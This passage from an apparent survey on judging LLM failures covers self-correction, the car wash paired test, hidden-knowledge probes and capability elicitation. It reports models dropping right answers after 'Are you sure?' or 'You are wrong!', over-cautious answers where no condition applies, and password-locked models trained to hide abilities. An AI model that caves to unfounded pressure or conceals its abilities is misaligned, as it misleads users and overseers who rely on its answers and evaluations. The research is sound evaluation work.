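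Sun tried to rule this out by using the second prompt from the start, and the score fell below the original 60.7%. But that prompt told the model its last answer had been uncertain when it hadn't answered yet, so a simple request to reason before answering would have been a better comparison. Two Qwen3 models, which started at 76% and 81%, gained only about one point from the method. DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 0.05 points on an easier exam where it already scored 91.1%.

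A model's confidence can still be useful where plain revision does harm. On BoolQ, Zhang found that revising every answer lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 80.8% to 72.3%, while a program that used signs of uncertainty to decide when to revise raised it to 86.0%. The same approach failed badly on the causal questions, where revision raised one coding model's accuracy from 56.1% to 83.7%, but the gain disappeared when the program decided which answers to revise. Zhang treats these results as exploratory because some of the records don't confirm that the program's training and test questions were separate.

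### "Are you sure?"

Users more often check an answer by expressing doubt. In the FlipFlop experiment (2023), Philippe Laban and colleagues challenged models' answers. The models changed their answers 46% of the time, and accuracy fell by an average of 17%. In *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models* (2024), Pawitan and Holmes asked three models to think again carefully. Accuracy fell for GPT-4 Turbo and Mistral Large 2 but not for GPT-4o. On one set of logic questions, an older version of GPT-4 changed 83% of its answers, compared with 18% for GPT-4o.

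More capable models have not all grown steadier. Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, gave four models 200 maths and reasoning questions and then challenged every answer, right or wrong. These are the numbers they got right:

| Model | First answer | After "Are you sure?" | After "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 174 | 166 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 67 | 114 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 132 | 49 |
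| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 79 | 77 |

When asked "Are you sure?", GPT-5.2 changed 72 right answers to wrong ones and corrected six wrong answers. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rarely changed its answers in response to that question, but it abandoned 93 right answers when told it was wrong. The maths had not changed, and Gemini 3 Pro kept nearly all its right answers in the same conversations, so the request alone can't explain the lost answers.

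A user's challenge may justify some doubt, because people don't usually challenge answers they believe. If users challenge wrong answers four times as often as right ones, a model that was 80% sure of its answer, or four to one, should be only 50% sure after a challenge. That doubt is a reason to recheck the answer, but not to switch to one the model can't support, and GPT-5.2's new answers were nearly always wrong. In these experiments, the challenge also carried no information about whether the answer was right, because it followed every answer.

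*Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the effect of a user's doubt separately from the effect of an answer the user suggests. Qwen2.5-7B first got 119 of 200 trivia questions right. When told only that its answer was wrong, it abandoned 71 correct answers and fixed 12 of its 81 errors. When asked to answer again, and to change its answer only if it was sure it had been wrong, it abandoned five correct answers and fixed no errors. When the user's challenge included the right answer, it fixed 65 errors. When the user suggested a plausible wrong answer, without saying that the model had made a mistake, it abandoned 77 correct answers.

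So someone who didn't know the answer could mislead the model as easily as someone who knew it could correct the model. That is understandable for trivia, because checking can't produce a fact the model never learned. Still, the model gave up most of its right answers after a remark that contained no facts.

Reasons can also mislead a model. *Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues, 2026) showed seven models an argument for a wrong option after they had answered correctly. With reasoning modes off, the models dropped between 17.5% and 97.3% of their right answers. GPT-5.1 dropped 23.4%, and 30.4% when the prompt said that GPT-5.1 had written the argument itself in an earlier session. All seven models changed their answers more often when the argument was described as their own. Because every first answer was right, the test measures only the harm from changing an answer, and a model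 that never changed its answer would get a perfect score.

Asking a model to revise its answer does more damage when the request hints that the answer is wrong. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) compared telling a model trained to solve chemistry problems that it was wrong with neutrally asking it to review its answer. When told it was wrong, the model dropped 22–32% of its right answers and fixed about 6% of its errors. After the last stage of training, its accuracy was about nine points lower when it was told it was wrong than when it was given the neutral request. After the first stage, the difference was under four points, so the later training had made the model more easily swayed.

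No single kind of pressure works best on every model. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026), simply expressing doubt swayed a Qwen model more than appealing to authority or emotion, while the emotional appeal worked best on a Llama model. Both models gave up a little over 40% of their right answers and fixed only 12–14% of their wrong ones.

The newest study, Ook Lee's *Room to Reconsider* (2026), finds that challenging a model's answer can help if the model has room to reason before answering again. Lee told four small models "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" and varied how much they could write before their final answer. With at most 96 tokens (fragments of text), Qwen3-4B fixed 12.3% of its errors on a general knowledge exam, but its accuracy fell by 1.3 points, which could be chance. With up to 1,024 tokens, it fixed 43.2% of its errors and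 gained 5.7 points. The share of correct answers it changed to wrong ones also rose, from 8.4% to 13.6%, but it had enough errors to begin with that the corrections outweighed the new mistakes. With the same increase in length, Qwen3-8B went from losing 2.6 points to gaining 3.8.

Short replies had therefore hidden much of the models' ability to correct themselves. But Lee collected the first answers without letting the models reason at all, so some of the gain again comes from reasoning for the first time. A concession such as "You're right" also doesn't show that a model has changed its answer. OLMo-2 7B opened about 80% of its longer replies with one, yet it abandoned only a fifth of its right answers.

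Lee also tried telling Qwen3-4B not to change its answer without a reason. With short replies, this had no measurable effect. The model still dropped 7.3% of its right answers, compared with 7.9% without the instruction. Giving it more room to reason did reduce these losses.

### Comparing revision with a fresh attempt

None of these rates shows by itself that a model has checked its answers. A model might have a 60% chance of getting any question right on each attempt. If it forgets its first answers and starts again, it will "recover" on 60% of the questions it got wrong and "spoil" 40% of those it got right, and its average score will still be 60%. A recovery rate of 35% could therefore mean that seeing the old answer made the model worse at finding the right one.

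On average, a fresh attempt with the same prompt fixes as many answers as it spoils. On maths, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro's request to reconsider did better, fixing 50,574 answers and spoiling 23,500. But answering, criticising and rewriting takes three model calls, which could instead be used for three independent attempts and a majority vote. On questions with two options, a vote would raise the imaginary model's accuracy from 60% to about 65%, so revision would have to beat 65% to be the better use of those calls.

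Every test of self-correction needs this comparison, with the same total amount of text and the same freedom to reason on both sides. In 2023, Huang and colleagues made a similar comparison for a method in which copies of a model debate their answers. With six answers per problem, debate scored 83.2% on word problems and a simple vote scored 85.3%.

*Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) compared Self-Refine and Reflexion, two well-known methods in which models criticise their work and try again, with repeated sampling that used the same number of calls. Three rounds of Self-Refine take seven calls, for example, so the paper compared them with seven independent attempts. Both methods did worse than repeated sampling in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters.

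Seeing its earlier answer can make a model do worse. In *Try Again, Don't Look Back* (2026), small models had up to eight tries at writing a working program. They either started afresh each time or saw their failed program and what happened when it ran. Starting afresh worked better for the two smaller models and equally well for the largest, which had 7 billion parameters. To find out why, the researchers also showed models their failed program with uninformative feedback. This lowered the two smaller models' success rate by six or seven points compared with starting afresh, and real feedback was not detectably better than uninformative feedback.

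Stronger models may be better at fixing their mistakes. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) gave four models five attempts at short programming tasks. For the three stronger ones, repairing a program using error messages worked at least as well as starting over and used less text. But an error message is outside information, so this result supports testing a program rather than asking a model whether it is sure.

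Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with repeated attempts. Their satisfiability results might well hold up in that comparison, because a model that can check each clause can also identify which attempt succeeded. The small gains on the expert exam seem less likely to hold up. For Sun and Lee, the most informative comparison would be with a fresh attempt that has room to reason and is made without access to the first answer.

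### When people change their answers

*Counterfactual Thinking and the First Instinct Fallacy* (2005), by Justin Kruger, Derrick Wirtz and Dale Miller, found that students who changed their exam answers were much more likely to gain marks than to lose them, although students are often told to stick with their first answer. The researchers looked for eraser marks on 1,561 psychology exam papers. Of 3,291 changed answers, 51% went from wrong to right, 25% from right to wrong, and 23% from one wrong answer to another.

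Most students nevertheless expected changing answers to hurt their scores. Kruger and colleagues attribute this to regret. Giving up a right answer is more frustrating than failing to correct a wrong one, so people remember it better and overestimate how often it happens.

The students corrected two wrong answers for each right answer they changed to a wrong one. The small model that d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro told to reconsider had almost the same ratio on maths. Gemini 3 Pro did better after "Are you sure?", correcting seven wrong answers and making two right answers wrong. GPT-5.2 made twelve right answers wrong for each wrong answer it corrected.

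These ratios aren't a fair comparison, because the students chose which answers to revisit and weren't told "You are wrong!" after every answer. They probably picked doubtful answers, much as Sun's method did, and a later question may sometimes have reminded them of something useful. We also can't work out a recovery rate or a harm rate for the students, because eraser marks don't show which answers they reconsidered and kept. The exam papers do show that people can often tell which of their answers need another look, a skill GPT-4 lacked in Tyen and colleagues' puzzles.

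## Checking that a prompt cured the fault: the car wash question

Like a request to check, any change to a prompt can fix some answers and spoil others. Before calling a new prompt a cure, a researcher must therefore also test it on questions where the old wrong answer would be right. Researchers have done this for a question that a Mastodon user called Kévin put to four chatbots in February 2026. He wanted to wash his car at a car wash 50 metres away and asked whether to walk or drive. Perplexity, ChatGPT, Claude and Mistral all told him to walk (Jo, 2026, *Prompt Architecture Determines Reasoning Quality*). The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be at the car wash.

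### Opper's test of 53 models

Opper, which sells access to many models through a single service, asked 53 of them Kévin's question. Wunderlich reports in *Car Wash Test on 53 leading AI models* that each model had to choose "walk" or "drive" and give its reasoning, with no other instructions.

When each model was run once, 11 of the 53 gave the right answer, which was to drive. Opper then ran every model ten more times. Five were right on all ten runs (Grok-4, Claude Opus 4.6 and three of Google's Gemini models), 15 on some, and 33 on none. The overall success rate was almost the same, 21% on the single runs and 20% on the 530 later ones, but the single runs did not show which models were reliable. Perplexity's Sonar was right the first time and wrong on the next ten runs, while GLM-4.7 was wrong the first time and right on six of the next ten.

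Sonar's right answer also had little to do with needing the car at the car wash. The reason given was that walking burns calories, and producing the food to replace them pollutes more than driving 50 metres. In the ten later runs, its answers gave much the same reason but recommended walking. One of Claude Sonnet 4.5's wrong answers came closer to the right reason. It mentioned that driving might make sense if the car had to go into the car wash anyway, but still recommended walking.

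Wunderlich writes that for the 33 models that never answered "drive", the correct answer "isn't accessible to them". Ten runs can't establish that, since a model with a 10% chance of being right would fail all ten 35% of the time. Wunderlich also writes that models fail this question because they apply a rule of thumb about short distances, not because they lack the capability, and that better context can help. Opper sells tools for adding context, and its evidence that the tools work comes from a different task.

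### What 10,000 people said

Opper had the survey company Rapidata ask 10,000 people the same question, with the same two options, to find out whether they would make the same mistake. 71.5% said to drive, fewer than Wunderlich had expected. GPT-5 had been right in seven of ten runs, so Wunderlich judged it about as reliable as the average person.

That comparison is loose, because seven right answers in ten runs are consistent with any true success rate from about 35% to 93%. GPT-5's answers to the same question did vary between runs, but each person answered only once, so the survey can't show whether the same 71.5% of people would always be right or whether most people would sometimes get it wrong.

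Some of the wrong answers may have been careless. Rapidata's respondents answer questions in mobile apps instead of watching an advertisement, and they gain nothing by being right. If careless people pressed a button at random, half of them would have been right by luck, so carelessness could explain all the wrong answers only if 57% of the sample was careless. The share could be smaller if people who skimmed the question saw "50 meters" and pressed "walk". But the models made the same mistake, so this would hardly be a flaw in the comparison.

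The question may also be ambiguous. People don't normally ask whether to walk or drive when only driving makes sense, so a cooperative listener might assume that both options make sense, perhaps because the car is already at the car wash. Walking would then be a sensible answer. If the models interpreted the question this way, telling them where the car is should prevent most of the failures.

### Adding facts and adding a method

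Jo, an independent researcher, tried this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the 33 models that never passed Opper's test. Jo had noticed that InterviewMate, a program that coaches people during job interviews, said "drive" when ordinary chatbots said "walk", and wanted to know which part of its prompt was responsible. The experiment raised the distance to 100 metres and ran the question 20 times under each of six prompts:

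| Added to the question | Right answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% |
| A role as an expert adviser | 0% |
| The role and facts about the user | 30% |
| The role and a reasoning framework | 85% |
| The role, the framework and the facts | 95% |
| All of these and further background | 100% |

In the facts given to the model, the user, Sarah, was at home and her Honda Civic was in the driveway. This removed the doubt about where the car was, yet the model recommended driving in only 6 of 20 runs. So ambiguity can explain some of the failures but not most.

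The framework, called STAR, comes from interview coaching. It required the model to set out the situation, the task, the action and the result. In all 17 successful runs, the model described the task as something to do with the car, such as getting it to the car wash. In the three failures, it described the task as getting the person there. The framework gave the model a method but no facts about the car, so the model could work out the right answer from the bare question once it had to write down the purpose of the trip.

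Jo also attributes a further ten percentage points to the facts and the last five to the background. But with 20 runs per prompt, the whole rise from 17 right answers to 20 could easily be luck (p = 0.23).

After each wrong answer, Jo asked how the car would get washed if the user walked. Claude then corrected itself in 19 of the 20 runs that had started with the plain question. But this follow-up gives away the key piece of reasoning, so it can't show that Claude would have found the mistake alone. Jo acknowledges that a neutral "Are you sure?" would have been a better test.

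The cure depended on the rest of the prompt. InterviewMate later began to say "walk", and Jo (2026) investigated why in *Prompt Complexity Dilutes Structured Reasoning*. The prompt that worked in the first study had about ten lines, but InterviewMate's prompt by then had more than 60, including instructions to "lead with specifics" and to keep most answers to between 30 and 60 words. On the newer Claude Sonnet 4.6, the short prompt got 100 right answers out of 100. The long prompt, which contained a similar version of the framework, got none out of 20 with one user's profile and six out of 20 with another's.

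According to Jo, the long prompt made the model answer before it had reasoned. In one reply, the model opened with "Short answer: Walk", went through the four steps, and ended by telling the user to drive. But that reply came from a separate trial and doesn't look typical. In the 20 runs that all failed, no reply mentioned that the car had to be at the car wash, so the model did not work out this condition even after answering. The long prompt also told the model to play a candidate in a job interview, which may have changed how it interpreted the question. Jo didn't give Sonnet 4.6 the plain question, so it might have scored well without the framework.

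### A second trip, for which walking is right

Neither of Jo's studies included a trip for which the user should walk. A prompt that made the model say "drive" every time would also have scored 100%. To rule this out, a researcher can ask about someone who wants to pick up a gift card at the car wash. The distance is the same, but the car can stay at home. Davis used the same reasoning when he tried GPT-3's nonsense prompt on unusual but meaningful questions.

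This is a paired test, in which a hidden condition applies in one version of a question and not in the other. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 such pairs with the help of an AI model for *The Model Says Walk*. The hidden conditions are of five kinds. Something may have to be at the destination, like the car; the chosen means may be unable to do the job, as when someone wants to carry a sofa home on foot; a precondition may fail; the place may not offer the service; or the timing may be wrong. The two versions in each pair differ in one fact, and their lengths differ by no more than two words.

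Each version offers two answers. Li and colleagues measure how often a model chooses the cautious one, meaning the one that respects the hidden condition, and define selectivity as a difference between two rates:

selectivity = rate of the cautious answer when the condition applies − rate when it does not

A perfect model has a selectivity of 1 − 0 = 1. A model that always says "drive" scores 1 − 1 = 0, and one that always says "walk" or answers by coin toss also scores 0. GPT-5.4 chose the cautious answer 92% of the time when the condition applied and 31% of the time when it didn't, so its selectivity was 0.92 − 0.31 = 0.61.

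Li and colleagues ran each version seven times on ten models in July 2026. These are five of the results, with the figures for human raters:

| | Condition applies | Condition does not apply | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.993 | 0.117 | 0.876 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 1.000 | 0.184 | 0.816 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.874 | 0.237 | 0.637 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.916 | 0.306 | 0.610 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 0.804 | 0.394 | 0.410 |
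| Human raters | 0.965 | 0.098 | 0.867 |

A test with only the first column would have made every model look better than it was. It would also have ranked Claude Opus 4.6 first, although Claude gave the cautious answer nearly a fifth of the time when there was no reason to. GPT-5.4 would have ranked above GPT-OSS-120B, which was slightly better at telling the two situations apart. In 29 of the 100 pairs, GPT-5.4 usually gave the cautious answer to both versions.

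The human figure of 0.867 is inflated because Li and colleagues used the same ratings to choose which pairs stayed in the test. Five people rated each version, and a pair stayed only if at least four of them chose the expected answer to each version. This removed pairs that confused people and would have lowered the human score. Under this rule, the human score for any pair is at least 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. GPT-5.4 scored about the same, but no pairs were removed because of its wrong answers. The raters were also a trained group of 22, some of whom saw revised versions of scenarios they had rated before. A fair human baseline would need new people to answer the final 100 pairs.

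Li and colleagues' own car wash scenario was among those that failed this screening, even after they rewrote it. Either version of the pair could have caused the failure, but Opper's 71.5% would also fall short of four people in five, so the most famous example of the fault is less clear-cut than the questions that replaced it.

### Prompts under the paired test

Three of the prompts that Li and colleagues tested resembled Jo's framework. One asked the model to think step by step, one to list the conditions necessary for the goal, and one to break the goal into steps or resources. They tested each prompt on four models and had planned these 12 comparisons in advance.

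After a correction for the number of comparisons, only one prompt improved selectivity, and only on one model. Breaking the goal into steps raised DeepSeek R1's selectivity by 0.04, from an already high 0.84. The estimated change in selectivity was negative in six of the 12 comparisons. For instance, when GPT-5.4 listed the necessary conditions, it did no better where a condition applied but gave the cautious answer five percentage points more often where none did.

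These results don't contradict Jo's. Claude Sonnet 4.5 started at 0% on a single question, whereas the four models in the paired test were already right at least 87% of the time when the condition applied, so they had little room to improve there. Most of their remaining mistakes were of the opposite kind. Each prompt was also tested in only one wording, so a better wording may exist.

A fourth prompt did more damage. It asked the model to imagine the most obvious resource or place in the question was unavailable and consider whether its answer would still work. Li and colleagues left this prompt out of the main comparison because it comes close to giving away what the test measures. With it, DeepSeek R1 gave the cautious answer 31 points more often when it wasn't needed, and its selectivity fell from 0.84 to about 0.53. Its score on the questions where the condition applied barely changed,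 so a test without the second half of each pair would have shown no harm.

A total score can also hide a loss. In an earlier set of 500 questions, Li and colleagues counted a question as right only if the model passed on all ten runs, which amounts to pass^10. Asking Llama 4 Scout to list the necessary conditions seemed to help:

| Questions | Plain prompt | With the list |
|---|---|---|
| All 500 | 51.2% | 57.8% |
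| Condition applies (142) | 66.9% | 57.0% |
| Condition removed (141) | 28.4% | 58.2% |

With the prompt, Llama answered about 42 more questions correctly where the condition had been removed, and about 14 fewer where it applied. The prompt corrected one fault, since Llama had been far too cautious about harmless trips. But anyone who adopted it to stop the car wash mistake would have made that kind of mistake more common.

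GPT-5.4 improved on both kinds of question in this larger set, by 11 and 12 points, although the same type of prompt lowered its selectivity on the 100 stricter pairs. Li and colleagues can't say which difference between the two tests caused the different results. In the larger set, the two versions of a question differed by ten words on average, so they differed in more than the hidden condition. Another AI model graded the answers, and people agreed with its grades less often when the condition had been removed.

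Automatic grading can go badly wrong on paired questions. Li and colleagues told GPT-5.4 which hidden condition each of the stricter pairs tested, then had it grade the answers. For the versions where the condition didn't apply, it marked 95 of 96 correct answers wrong because it applied the condition anyway, the same mistake an over-cautious model makes. When it saw only the question, the correct answer and the reply, it graded all 480 replies correctly.

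### How distance and purpose combine

To examine why models answer "walk", Li and colleagues tested seven openly available models, varying the distance to the car wash from 10 metres to 100 kilometres. For comparison, they also asked about going to a coffee shop, where the right answer does depend on distance. They read off the probabilities of "walk" and "drive" without letting the models write anything, and recorded the difference between the logarithms of the two, so that a positive score favours walking.

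In six of the seven models, the score for the car wash started above zero and fell as the distance grew, much as the score for the coffee shop did. If the purpose of the trip had decided the answer, the car wash score would have been below zero at every distance. Qwen3-32B is typical. At 10 metres its score was 8.4 for the coffee shop and 4.9 for the car wash, or odds of about 4,400 to 1 and 130 to 1 in favour of walking. The need to bring the car therefore cut the odds by a factor of about 33. The model first preferred to drive at 2 kilometres for the car wash and at 5 kilometres for coffee.

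The hidden condition therefore shifted the decision but didn't determine it. GPT-OSS-120B, the exception, preferred driving to the car wash at every distance, but its preference also varied with distance much as it did for coffee. Even someone who understands the errand might be surer about driving 50 kilometres than 50 metres, so this variation alone isn't a mistake. But it suggests that a right answer can come from the same weighing of cues as a wrong one, if the hidden condition shifts the decision more or distance affects it less.

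In some other situations, the shift was usually large enough. For example, when the trip involved carrying a heavy purchase home, four of six models chose the workable option at every distance. Li and colleagues also replaced the distance or the purpose with other words to see which mattered more. The distance usually did, but the ratio of the two effects ranged from 0.5 to 38 depending on the model and the replacement, so they treat it only as a rough ranking.

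The models in this experiment had to answer at once, so their answers may differ from what they would say after reasoning. GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving, the correct answer, under all six wordings of the question, but it was right in only one of ten runs in Opper's test, where it had to write out its reasoning. The two tests also used different wordings and distances, so the reasoning may not explain the different results.

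### Newer models

Newer models seem to have learned to answer the original question correctly. In Opper's *If I am 50 meters away from the car wash*, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 all chose to drive and explained that the car had to be there. Each answered only once. Claude also called it "a classic trick question". By then the question and its answer had spread widely online, so later models may have met them in training. They may equally have become better at noticing conditions like the need to bring the car, and we can no longer use this question to tell which explanation is right.

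Reasoning before answering often, but not always, helps models with the car wash question. In *The Carwash Test, Part II* (May 2026), Christopher Horrocks told ordinary chat apps that his car was dirty and the car wash was 100 feet away. With thinking turned off, GPT-5.2, 5.3, 5.4 and 5.5 all said to walk, in identical words. With thinking on, all of them but GPT-5.4 said to drive. Qwen3.6-Plus was wrong in every mode.

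The Carwash Test's *Methodology* counts only the first reply in a fresh chat. Most set-ups got one run on a given date, so differences between them may be luck. DeepSeek R1 failed in April and passed in May, which Horrocks attributes to an update, but Sonar's answers in Opper's test changed just as much from one run to the next.

GPT-5.4's trouble does appear elsewhere. In Li and colleagues' pairs, it chose the cautious answer only 47% of the time when the hidden condition was that something had to be at the destination, but every time for the other four kinds of hidden condition. It could make the connection with a small hint. In Opper's *I want to wash my car. The car wash is 50m away*, the options mentioned the car, and all six models, including GPT-5.4, chose taking it over walking.

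The ten models in the paired test chose the cautious answer 73% of the time on the 16 questions of this kind, compared with at least 92% on each of the others. When someone asked whether to walk across the street to have new tyres put on their car, the models said to drive only 46% of the time on average. But Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were right on every run of all 16 questions, so even then not every model had this weakness. The paired test doesn't include the four models that Opper found answering correctly, so it can't show whether they still have the weakness on less familiar questions.

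A harder test suggests that related mistakes continued into the spring of 2026. In *Would You Walk to the Car Wash?*, Wu, Xue and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models 1,145 requests that can't work, such as carrying water in a slotted spoon, and surrounded the impossible part with distracting numbers. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, refusing for the right reason 54.8% of the time, and GPT-5.5 did so 45.5% of the time. These rates are weak evidence about everyday use, because Wu and colleagues selected requests that a strong model had failed.

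They also took cases in which four models had noticed the problem but carried on anyway, and asked the models again without the original task. More than 90% of the new answers were right. This confirms that the models had the relevant knowledge, which their first replies had already shown by mentioning the problem.

Telling models to check whether a task is possible before starting raised their scores substantially. But every request in the test was impossible, so a model that objected to everything would have scored 100%. Researchers would need to test the same prompts on matching requests that are possible, such as carrying water in a jug, to tell whether the models had become better at spotting impossible tasks or just more likely to object.

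## Deciding what a failure shows

No single check settles what a failure means, and they work best in a fixed order. The first is whether the request lacked a fact that people would also have needed, because if it did, the failure is weak evidence about the model. The second is to run the plain prompt repeatedly, since nobody can tell whether a new wording or a higher effort setting has helped without knowing how often the plain prompt succeeds. If a change then seems to fix the failure, the last check is to test it on a paired question for which the old answer is right.

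| Result | Explanation that gains support | Rival that remains |
|---|---|---|
| A missing fact or goal cures the failure | The request was incomplete | A reasonable person would have managed without it |
| Rewording changes the success rate | The model has the ability but uses it unreliably | Chance, or a hint in the new wording |
| Some runs succeed | The model has the ability but uses it unreliably | Lucky guesses or partial knowledge |
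| More effort helps | The model has the ability but reasoned too little | It can't do the task without writing out its working |
| Rechecking helps | The model can find its own mistakes | A fresh attempt would have done as well |
| Nothing helps | The model lacks the ability | Nobody has found the right prompt, or the official answer is wrong |

### Three trays of biscuits

Suppose someone asks a model when to start baking three trays of biscuits, for 20 minutes each, to finish by six. The model says 5:40 in 38 of 40 runs and 5:00 in the other two. The user expected 5:00 because the oven holds only one tray. But when 40 people get the same question, 18 of them also say 5:40, so the request was incomplete.

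The user adds "My oven holds one tray at a time." Now 38 of 40 people answer 5:00, and the model outputs 5:00 in 22 of 40 runs. The missing fact explains much of the original failure, but not the remaining 18 wrong answers.

A success rate of 55% could mean that the model has the ability but uses it unreliably. But a model that chose at random between the two obvious times would score about the same. To distinguish these explanations, a researcher changes the added sentence to say that the oven holds all three trays, which makes 5:40 right. The model gives 5:40 in 39 of 40 runs, so its answer depends on the size of the oven, and its selectivity is 0.55 − 0.025 = 0.525. If it had still given 5:00 about half the time, guessing would have been the better explanation.

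Ten wordings of the one-tray question, run 40 times each, have success rates between 45% and 65%. If all ten wordings worked equally well, the best and worst would still typically differ by about 24 points by chance, so this 20-point gap is no reason to think the wording matters.

At a high effort setting, the model gets the one-tray question right in 38 of 40 runs, but it still gives 5:40 for the larger oven in 39 of 40. At the default setting, 22 of 40 answers are right. Asking the model to check its answers corrects nine of the 18 wrong ones and changes one right answer to a wrong one, which brings the total to 30. A fresh attempt with the same amount of reasoning allowed gets 31 right, so there is no sign that looking back at the first answer helped.

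Finally, the researcher tries 100 new problems of the same kind, such as scheduling several loads of washing on one machine. The model solves 54 at the default setting and 93 at the high one. The original request was therefore incomplete, and the model can do this kind of planning but does it unreliably by default. It may be unable to plan like this without writing out its reasoning, but that hardly matters to a user who can change the setting.

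### Right answers that never come out

So far, every check has judged the model by its output. Researchers who can read a model's internal numbers can also look for right answers that it doesn't give, much as psychologists watched where babies looked instead of what they did with their hands. They train a probe, a small classifier that uses these numbers, taken while the model processes an answer, to estimate whether the answer is right.

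Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, trained probes to predict from a model's internal activations whether its answer was right, using versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. The probes worked best at the words that carry the answer, such as "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. On trivia questions, the probe for one Mistral model had an 85% chance of scoring a random right answer above a random wrong one, compared with 75% for the best method that used only the model's output.

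They then drew 30 answers to each question and used the probe to choose one. This helped little where the model was usually right. But on some groups of questions that it usually got wrong, or where right and wrong answers were about equally common, accuracy rose by 30 to 40 points. On those questions, the model's internal numbers tended to indicate the right answer even though the model didn't usually give it.

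In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) looked for facts that a model never states. They asked three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on authors, manufacturers, record labels and spouses. They sampled 1,000 answers to each question and added the right answer if it was missing.

To measure knowledge of a fact, Gekhman and colleagues paired every right answer with every wrong one and counted the share of pairs in which the right answer scored higher. Some scores came from the model's output, such as the probability it gave to an answer, or to "True" when asked whether the answer was correct. The probe's scores came from the model's internal numbers. If the probe ranks clearly more pairs correctly than any output-based method, they call the difference hidden knowledge.

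One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine called the B58, and Gemma 2 gave "BMW" a probability of 76% and "Volvo" 1.2%. It never produced the full answer, "Volvo Buses", in 1,000 attempts. Each of two right answers was paired with each of four wrong ones, making eight pairs. Ranking by probability put the right answer first in three pairs, asking the model to judge each answer did so in five, and the probe did so in all eight.

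Overall, the probe scored 40% higher than the best output-based method, with a gap of 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. On 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced that answer in 1,000 attempts. The figure fell to 7.2% when counting only cases where the model also gave the right answer a probability below 1%. Some of these cases may be luck, since a random ranking of one right answer and four wrong ones puts the right one first a fifth of the time. But luck can't explain the overall gap, which was statistically significant for all 12 combinations of model and question type.

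A probe is a trained model, so it might have learned the answers in training instead of finding them in the language model. Gekhman and colleagues guarded against this by using a very simple probe and keeping the test facts out of its training data. They also trained it mostly on questions the language model could already answer, so that it would learn how known right answers differ from wrong ones. Such a probe is very unlikely to supply a fact that was missing from its training data, such as who wrote a particular book.

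The probe could still learn general clues, for example that right answers tend to be more specific. *Two Pathways to Truthfulness* (2026) gives some reason to worry about this. It finds that models encode truthfulness partly through the link between question and answer and partly through evidence in the answer alone. Researchers could check by training the same kind of probe on a model too small to have learned the facts. If that probe ranked the answers nearly as well, it would be using such clues.

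Probes also don't transfer well between tasks. When Orgad and colleagues trained a probe on one kind of task and tested it on another, it rarely beat methods based on the model's output probabilities, except when the two tasks needed similar skills.

Hidden knowledge is of limited use to someone who needs an answer. Using the probe to choose among the 1,000 answers raised accuracy only from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among them. But hidden knowledge matters to the dispute about prompting because it suggests that a model can fail 1,000 times on a fact it has stored. Gekhman and colleagues used one wording for each question, so another prompt might have brought out some of these facts. They also tested only small models, so their results don't show how large the gap is in today's best ones.

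### A little training as a test

Another way to check whether the prompt is to blame is to train the model briefly on the task and see whether the failure disappears. The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist (2021) recommended this in *larger language models may disappoint you*, an unfinished draft that the blogger no longer fully endorsed. People testing whether a mouse can solve a maze put food at the end to give it a reason to try. GPT-3, by contrast, had learned only to continue text, so a low score on a prompt could mean either that it failed to guess what the user wanted or that it couldn't do the task. Training on examples largely removes the first possibility.

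With up to 100 examples in the prompt, GPT-3 did about as well on most tasks as BERT-Large, a model 500 times smaller that had received ordinary training on each task. Either GPT-3 could do much more than its prompts revealed, or its extra size had helped little. Nostalgebraist thought that no amount of prompting could show which was true.

Training may teach the model something new. Nostalgebraist doubted that this mattered much, because similar benefits come from adjusting only a small set of parameters in a way that mostly strengthens or weakens existing patterns.

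Greenblatt and Roger (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, tested the method on abilities they knew were there. They trained models to hide some abilities unless the prompt contained a password, then tried to recover those abilities without the password. A few good demonstrations were often enough. Training on one hidden ability also restored others, even some with different passwords, which the demonstrations could hardly have taught. Reinforcement learning, which needs only scores for the model's answers, often worked too. The method was less reliable without good demonstrations, and people may be unable to provide them for tasks a model does better than they do.

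In similar experiments, *The Elicitation Game* found that further training worked best for recovering abilities that researchers had hidden in a model. Putting examples in the prompt or writing the start of the model's answer worked fairly well, but directly changing the model's internal numbers did not. Abilities hidden on purpose may be easier to recover than those a model fails to use for other reasons.

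*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) warns that good demonstrations can teach a model behaviour it would not have produced by itself. If training on ten examples of quite different problems cures a failure, that is strong evidence that the model already had the ability, but a cure that takes 100,000 examples of nearly the same problem is weak evidence. Training a weaker model on the same examples would help to show how much they teach. If a model still fails after well-chosen training, the evidence that it lacks the ability is much stronger than if only prompts have failed.

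### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Developers use large-scale reinforcement learning to make reasoning models. A program scores the model's answers, and training makes the kinds of answer that score well more likely. Researchers disagree about whether this gives the model new abilities or only makes it use its existing ones more reliably.

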